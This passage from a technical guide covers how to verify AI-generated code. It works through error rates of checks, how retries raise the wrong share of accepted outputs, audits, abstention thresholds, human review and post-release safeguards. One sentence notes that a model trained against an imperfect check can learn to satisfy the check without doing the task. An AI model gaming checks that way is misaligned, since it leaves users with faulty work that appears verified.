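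### When to use each method

These methods are most useful where better evidence is missing or too expensive to collect for every output.

| What the pipeline needs | Method to try | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about new code that has no expected results | Group several programs by behaviour | Ask the requester about inputs on which the groups differ |
| A check that doesn't repeat a common mistake | Solve a reverse or related problem | Treat disagreement as a reason to investigate and agreement as moderate evidence |
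| An independent view of a finished change | Use a reviewer from another model family | Run the failing input that it names |
| A quick way to choose what to test first | Read internal signals or ask for a short review | Test the most suspicious outputs first, but don't skip the required tests for the rest |

A review usually needs only one model call, so it is the easiest of these methods to run on every output. Grouping answers works better for small functions that the pipeline can run many times without side effects. It would work poorly for infrastructure definitions if the pipeline had to deploy dozens of versions to compare them, although the pipeline could compare their plans instead.

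A team should measure the error rates of whichever method it uses on examples of its own kind of work, including some outputs that are missing a requirement. It should also check the labels on those examples by hand, starting with the ones where the reviewer's verdict differs from the label.

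## Deciding what to accept, retry or send to a person

A team can work out how many of the accepted outputs will be wrong if it has measured the check's error rates and knows what share of the model's outputs are correct before any check runs.

### How many accepted outputs are wrong

Call the share of correct outputs p, the check's false acceptance rate f and its false rejection rate r. Wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − p)f of all outputs, and correct outputs that pass make up p(1 − r). The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

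(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − r)]

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the check passes 8% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Wrong** | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| **Total** | 776 | 224 | 1,000 |

Of the 776 accepted outputs, 16 (about 2.1%) are wrong. With the same check and a less accurate model, that share would be higher: 7.8% if half of the model's outputs were correct, and 25% if only a fifth were. A team that measures 2% on routine requests therefore can't assume the same rate for harder ones.

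Tests can pass a larger share of wrong outputs when the model is stronger, as can the judges of coding-agent patches described earlier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the check and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

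The stronger model can still be the better choice, because it makes fewer mistakes. If Vicuna-7B got 10% of its programs right and GPT-4o got 90%, and the tests never rejected a correct program, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

### What retries do to that share

In the earlier repair-loop example, every attempt at every task had the same chance of success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes retries riskier. Suppose the model always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the other 20%, and the pipeline retries every rejected task against the same check.

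| Attempts allowed | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Tasks still failing | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 16 | 224 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 798 | 31 | 171 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 800 | 44 | 156 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 800 | 68 | 132 | 7.9% |
| 10 | 800 | 113 | 87 | 12.4% |

After the first attempt, the model can solve only 40 of the 224 remaining tasks. The second attempt adds 38 correct outputs and 15 wrong ones, and from the third attempt on, nearly every newly accepted output is wrong.

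Ignoring computing costs, the second attempt is worth making only if the harm from a wrong output is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

The table assumes that each wrong output has an independent 8% chance of passing. If the tests instead passed every wrong output on 8% of the tasks and caught every wrong output on the rest, all 16 false acceptances would happen on the first attempt and retries would add none. Real checks are probably somewhere in between. A repair loop could accept more wrong outputs than the table shows, because each failure message helps the model fix the case that failed without fixing the underlying fault.

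This argument about retries comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They modelled tasks as easy or hard, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. The model solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones at each attempt, and 42% of the tasks are hard. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard:

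| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Wrong share of programs accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

A program that passes at the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect by giving models up to 200 attempts at each problem. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. At ten times the benefit, their theoretical model gave a best limit of zero attempts for almost every language model. The exact limits won't carry over to a current pipeline because the models are old, the problems are short, and false acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts for some models.

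For a single task, more attempts don't change the odds that an accepted output is wrong. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct output after N attempts as

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For a given task, let s be the chance that an attempt is accepted and a the chance that it is both correct and accepted. As the number of attempts N grows, the chance that the pipeline returns something approaches 1, but the share of accepted outputs that are correct stays at a/s. Over many tasks, the average share gets worse because the easy tasks are accepted first, leaving the harder ones to be retried.

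A strict check can also do harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single patch through a judge model lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. Such a filter is not worth using if a wrong patch does no more harm than a missing one, but it may be if wrong patches do much more harm.

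When tasks share a budget of attempts, the number of tasks solved is a misleading measure of how well the check works. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) found in simulations that false acceptances can raise this number, because they end work on hard tasks early and leave more attempts for the others.

Training a model against an imperfect check carries a related risk, since the model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task.

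### Adding a second check

Suppose two checks each pass 10% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, only 1% of wrong outputs pass both. If they miss the same cases, 10% still pass and the second check adds nothing. In general, the share of wrong outputs that pass both is the first check's false acceptance rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second check also misses. In this example, the result is below 1% if the second check catches more than 90% of the first check's misses.

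False rejections add up too. Two checks that each reject 5% of correct outputs together reject almost 10% if those errors are independent, and five such checks reject 23%. An extra check that catches few wrong outputs can therefore still noticeably increase false rejections.

Repeating the same kind of check often helps less than expected. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judge models on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting helps when most judges recognise most wrong answers, which a team can only find out by measuring.

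Adding more tests from the same source can have little effect. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks that rest on a false premise. Raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the selection method picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that checking ever smaller parts of a solution for errors caught more wrong solutions at first, but the gain then levelled off.

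Two checks can look different and still share a mistake. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a program had to select at least as many black balls as white ones, but the model's program always selected equal numbers. The postcondition the model wrote should have exposed the error, but it repeated the same calculation and so accepted the wrong answer.

A second check is more useful if its evidence comes from a different source than the first check's. In the storage example, reading back the retention period would have caught the fault, but another security scanner would not have helped. A team can measure the overlap between two checks by running both on the same wrong outputs and counting how many pass both.

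### Measuring a check

A team can estimate a check's false acceptance rate by planting faults in correct outputs and counting how many pass. The estimate depends heavily on which faults the team plants. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five short functions with textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages, and found every mistake in every run. Other functions broke a professional convention, such as one that calculated an insurance premium with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. AI reviewers' detection rates for these faults ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model.

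If the reviewer had been tested only on the textbook faults, it would have seemed perfect. A useful test set should also include omissions, breaches of the team's own conventions, and real mistakes from the model in use.

The team estimates the false rejection rate by running the check on outputs it knows to be correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of the checks in a benchmark for coding agents. The researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The reference program passed the checks, but that couldn't show whether a program that followed the specification could reach the required scores. The outputs used to test a check should therefore include correct ones that differ from the reference.

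Neither method measures the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To estimate it, the team has to pick accepted outputs at random and have someone examine them thoroughly. If a share q of the accepted outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no faults in 300 of them is (1 − q)^300, which is about 4.9% at q = 1%. If the reviewer finds no faults in 300 outputs, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

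| Faults found in 300 | Upper limit on the wrong share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

If an audit finds no faults, the upper limit on the share of faulty outputs is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs examined, so showing that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no faults found. This limit holds only if auditors find every fault. If they find only 70%, a limit of 1% becomes about 1.4%.

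The sample has to be random, because choosing suspicious outputs would overstate the problem and choosing convenient ones would understate it. The results also apply only to the mix of tasks sampled. If 290 of the 300 outputs were simple edits to configuration files, the audit gives almost no information about controller programs.

Auditing some rejected outputs as well gives the false acceptance rate. In the first example, 16 of the 776 accepted outputs and 184 of the 224 rejected ones are wrong, so the check passed 16 of 200 wrong outputs, or 8%.

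### Holding back uncertain outputs

A pipeline can also *abstain*, or return no output, when confidence in the output is too low. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to when to abstain. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and filling in JSON fields. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

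A team can instead set the threshold using tasks whose answers it knows, which is called calibration. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, do this for short programs:

1. For each calibration task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests.
2. The pipeline groups the programs by their outputs on those tests, as in Ravuri's method. One possible score is the share of programs in the largest group.
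3. Trusted tests show how often the model really fails the task.
4. For each possible threshold, a statistical test determines whether the average risk is below a chosen tolerance, with 90% confidence.
5. Among the thresholds that pass, the team can pick the one that abstains least. On a new task, the pipeline abstains if the score is below that threshold.

The generated tests need filtering first. If the task is to compute Fibonacci numbers, a test might use a negative input, for which one correct program raises an error, another returns 0 and a third recurses forever. The method removes tests that make many programs crash or produce widely different outputs. This could also remove an input like −12 in the digit-sum problem, where the disagreement reveals a real gap in the request.

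With a tolerance of 20%, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to abstain on about 30% of the tasks in one benchmark. With a threshold based only on the probability the model assigned to its own text, it had to abstain on more than 80%.

Zhou and colleagues define risk as the chance that three programs are all wrong. Their tolerance limits the average risk over every task, with abstentions counted as zero, so the average risk on answered tasks can be higher than the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.20 and the pipeline abstains on 30% of tasks, the average risk on the rest could be as high as 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%.

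Kotte sets a target for the emitted outputs alone and shows how much abstention that requires at the very least. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target is α, the pipeline must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 20% of outputs are wrong and the target is 2%, the pipeline must hold back at least 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, of all outputs. Even with a perfect score, it has to remove about 184 of the 200 wrong outputs in every 1,000. With real scores, it also holds back correct outputs. At targets of up to 20%, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target that Kotte tried, mostly because the models made too many mistakes to begin with.

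The guarantee no longer holds when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Zhou and colleagues had better results when they moved a threshold between two benchmarks, but both consist of short Python problems. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a new type of customer can invalidate the old calibration.

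A monitor that was continually given the correct answers, including those for held-back outputs, met the target in all 16 of Kotte's cases. Feedback on emitted outputs alone can't guarantee that a monitor will meet the target under arbitrary changes, which is another reason to audit some held-back outputs.

### Sending outputs to a person

A review is worthwhile if it saves more on average than it costs. Suppose a review costs $20 and finds 70% of faults, and a wrong output costs $2,000. If q is the chance that an output is wrong, a review saves q × 0.7 × $2,000 on average, which exceeds its cost when q is above 1.4%. At the 2.1% from the first example, it would pay to review every accepted output. If a wrong output cost only $500, the threshold would rise to 5.7%, and it would make more sense to review only the riskier groups, such as outputs that passed after several attempts.

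The team can measure the 70% by slipping known-wrong outputs into the review queue and removing them before release.

Showing reviewers a model's comments may not help them find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. They found a greater number of minor issues, but not of serious ones, and saved no time. The comments also drew their attention to different parts of the code.

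Knowing who wrote an output can also bias the reviewer's verdict. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security faults. Learning that a model had written their preferred fix led participants to switch to the human-written one, regardless of technical merit. It would be sensible to hide the author, and any model's comments, until the reviewer has given a first verdict.

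The reviewer should see:

- the request and the confirmed requirements, starting with those that no check covers
- the result of every check, including any that couldn't decide
- an input on which alternative outputs behave differently, with each result
- any edits that the request doesn't seem to need

The reviewer's page on the cooling pump should start with the fact that nobody has tested whether the pump moves enough water. The reviewer could easily overlook this if a row of passed checks came first.

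It is hard to measure whether busy reviewers let more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of a change labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference probably reflects busier developers. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance, although a team that counted only bug fixes would have blamed the AI-written code.

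### Limiting the damage after release

Some wrong outputs will get past every check and reviewer, so a pipeline also needs ways to detect them in use. A *runtime check* tests the released program's behaviour while it runs. For the billing files, it could block the deletion of any file less than 90 days old. It covers situations that the tests didn't include, but someone still has to know the rule to write the check.

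*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn existing tests into runtime checks. In one example from ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates programs on many computers, a test adds a child to a node, removes it and confirms that the list of children is empty. A faulty version that always returns an empty list passes this test. The runtime check keeps its own record of the children added and removed, so it detects the fault as soon as a program adds a child.

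The method produced 334 runtime checks from 400 tests in four Java systems, and 300 of the checks raised no false alarms when the researchers ran the full test suites. On ZooKeeper, the checks caught 26 of 1,822 planted faults that the original tests had run but missed. The number is low partly because the researchers reran the same tests with the checks switched on. Of 30 sampled faults that the checks missed, 18 didn't change the program's behaviour, and the tests never triggered the other 12.

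It makes sense for a new runtime check only to record violations at first, and to block operations once false alarms are rare. In longer runs of ZooKeeper with deliberate network faults, only 169 of 5.5 million calls to the checks raised a false alarm, but each of the 80 checks ran for five minutes, so there was still an average of one false alarm every 2.4 minutes. The checks also slowed the four systems by 2.7% to 40.3%.

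A *staged release* limits how many people a fault can affect. The team sends a small share of the work to the new version, watches the results and then increases the share. If a fault affects one use in 1,000, it has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 3,000 uses, but the team still needs a way to detect it. For silent errors, the team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their results, while continuing to use the old version's.

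Some faults, such as the missing retention rule, also take longer to appear than a staged release lasts.

*Rollback*, or returning to the previous version, can restore a program or a configuration file, but it can't bring back a deleted invoice or undo damage to a machine. If an output can destroy something, the team needs backups or a delay before permanent deletion, and should test recovery before relying on it.

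### Choosing a rule by the cost of an error

The right rule depends on how much harm a wrong output would do, how soon someone would notice and whether anyone could undo it. The limits below are starting points that a team should adjust using its own audits. An output whose errors would be easy to fix but hard to notice belongs in a stricter row than the ease of fixing them alone suggests.

| Cost of a wrong output | Before acceptance | Retries | Human review | After release |
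|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo, such as a throwaway script | Format checks and a trial run | Up to five | Only if every attempt fails | Fix faults as users find them |
| Moderate and quickly noticed, such as a change to an internal website | The existing tests and a new test for the change | Two or three | Failed tasks and a regular random audit | Staged release with rollback |
| High or slow to appear, such as a retention rule or a design simulation | A check for each requirement, with two kinds of evidence for the critical ones | One, followed by a final check that the repair loop hasn't used | Every unchecked requirement and every output that needed a retry | Runtime checks, backups and comparison with the old version |
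| Severe or irreversible, such as a program that controls a plant | All of the above, plus proofs of the safety rules where possible and tests on a simulated plant | Only after an engineer has examined the failure | Every output | Tests on the real plant, a separate safety system and a way to take manual control |
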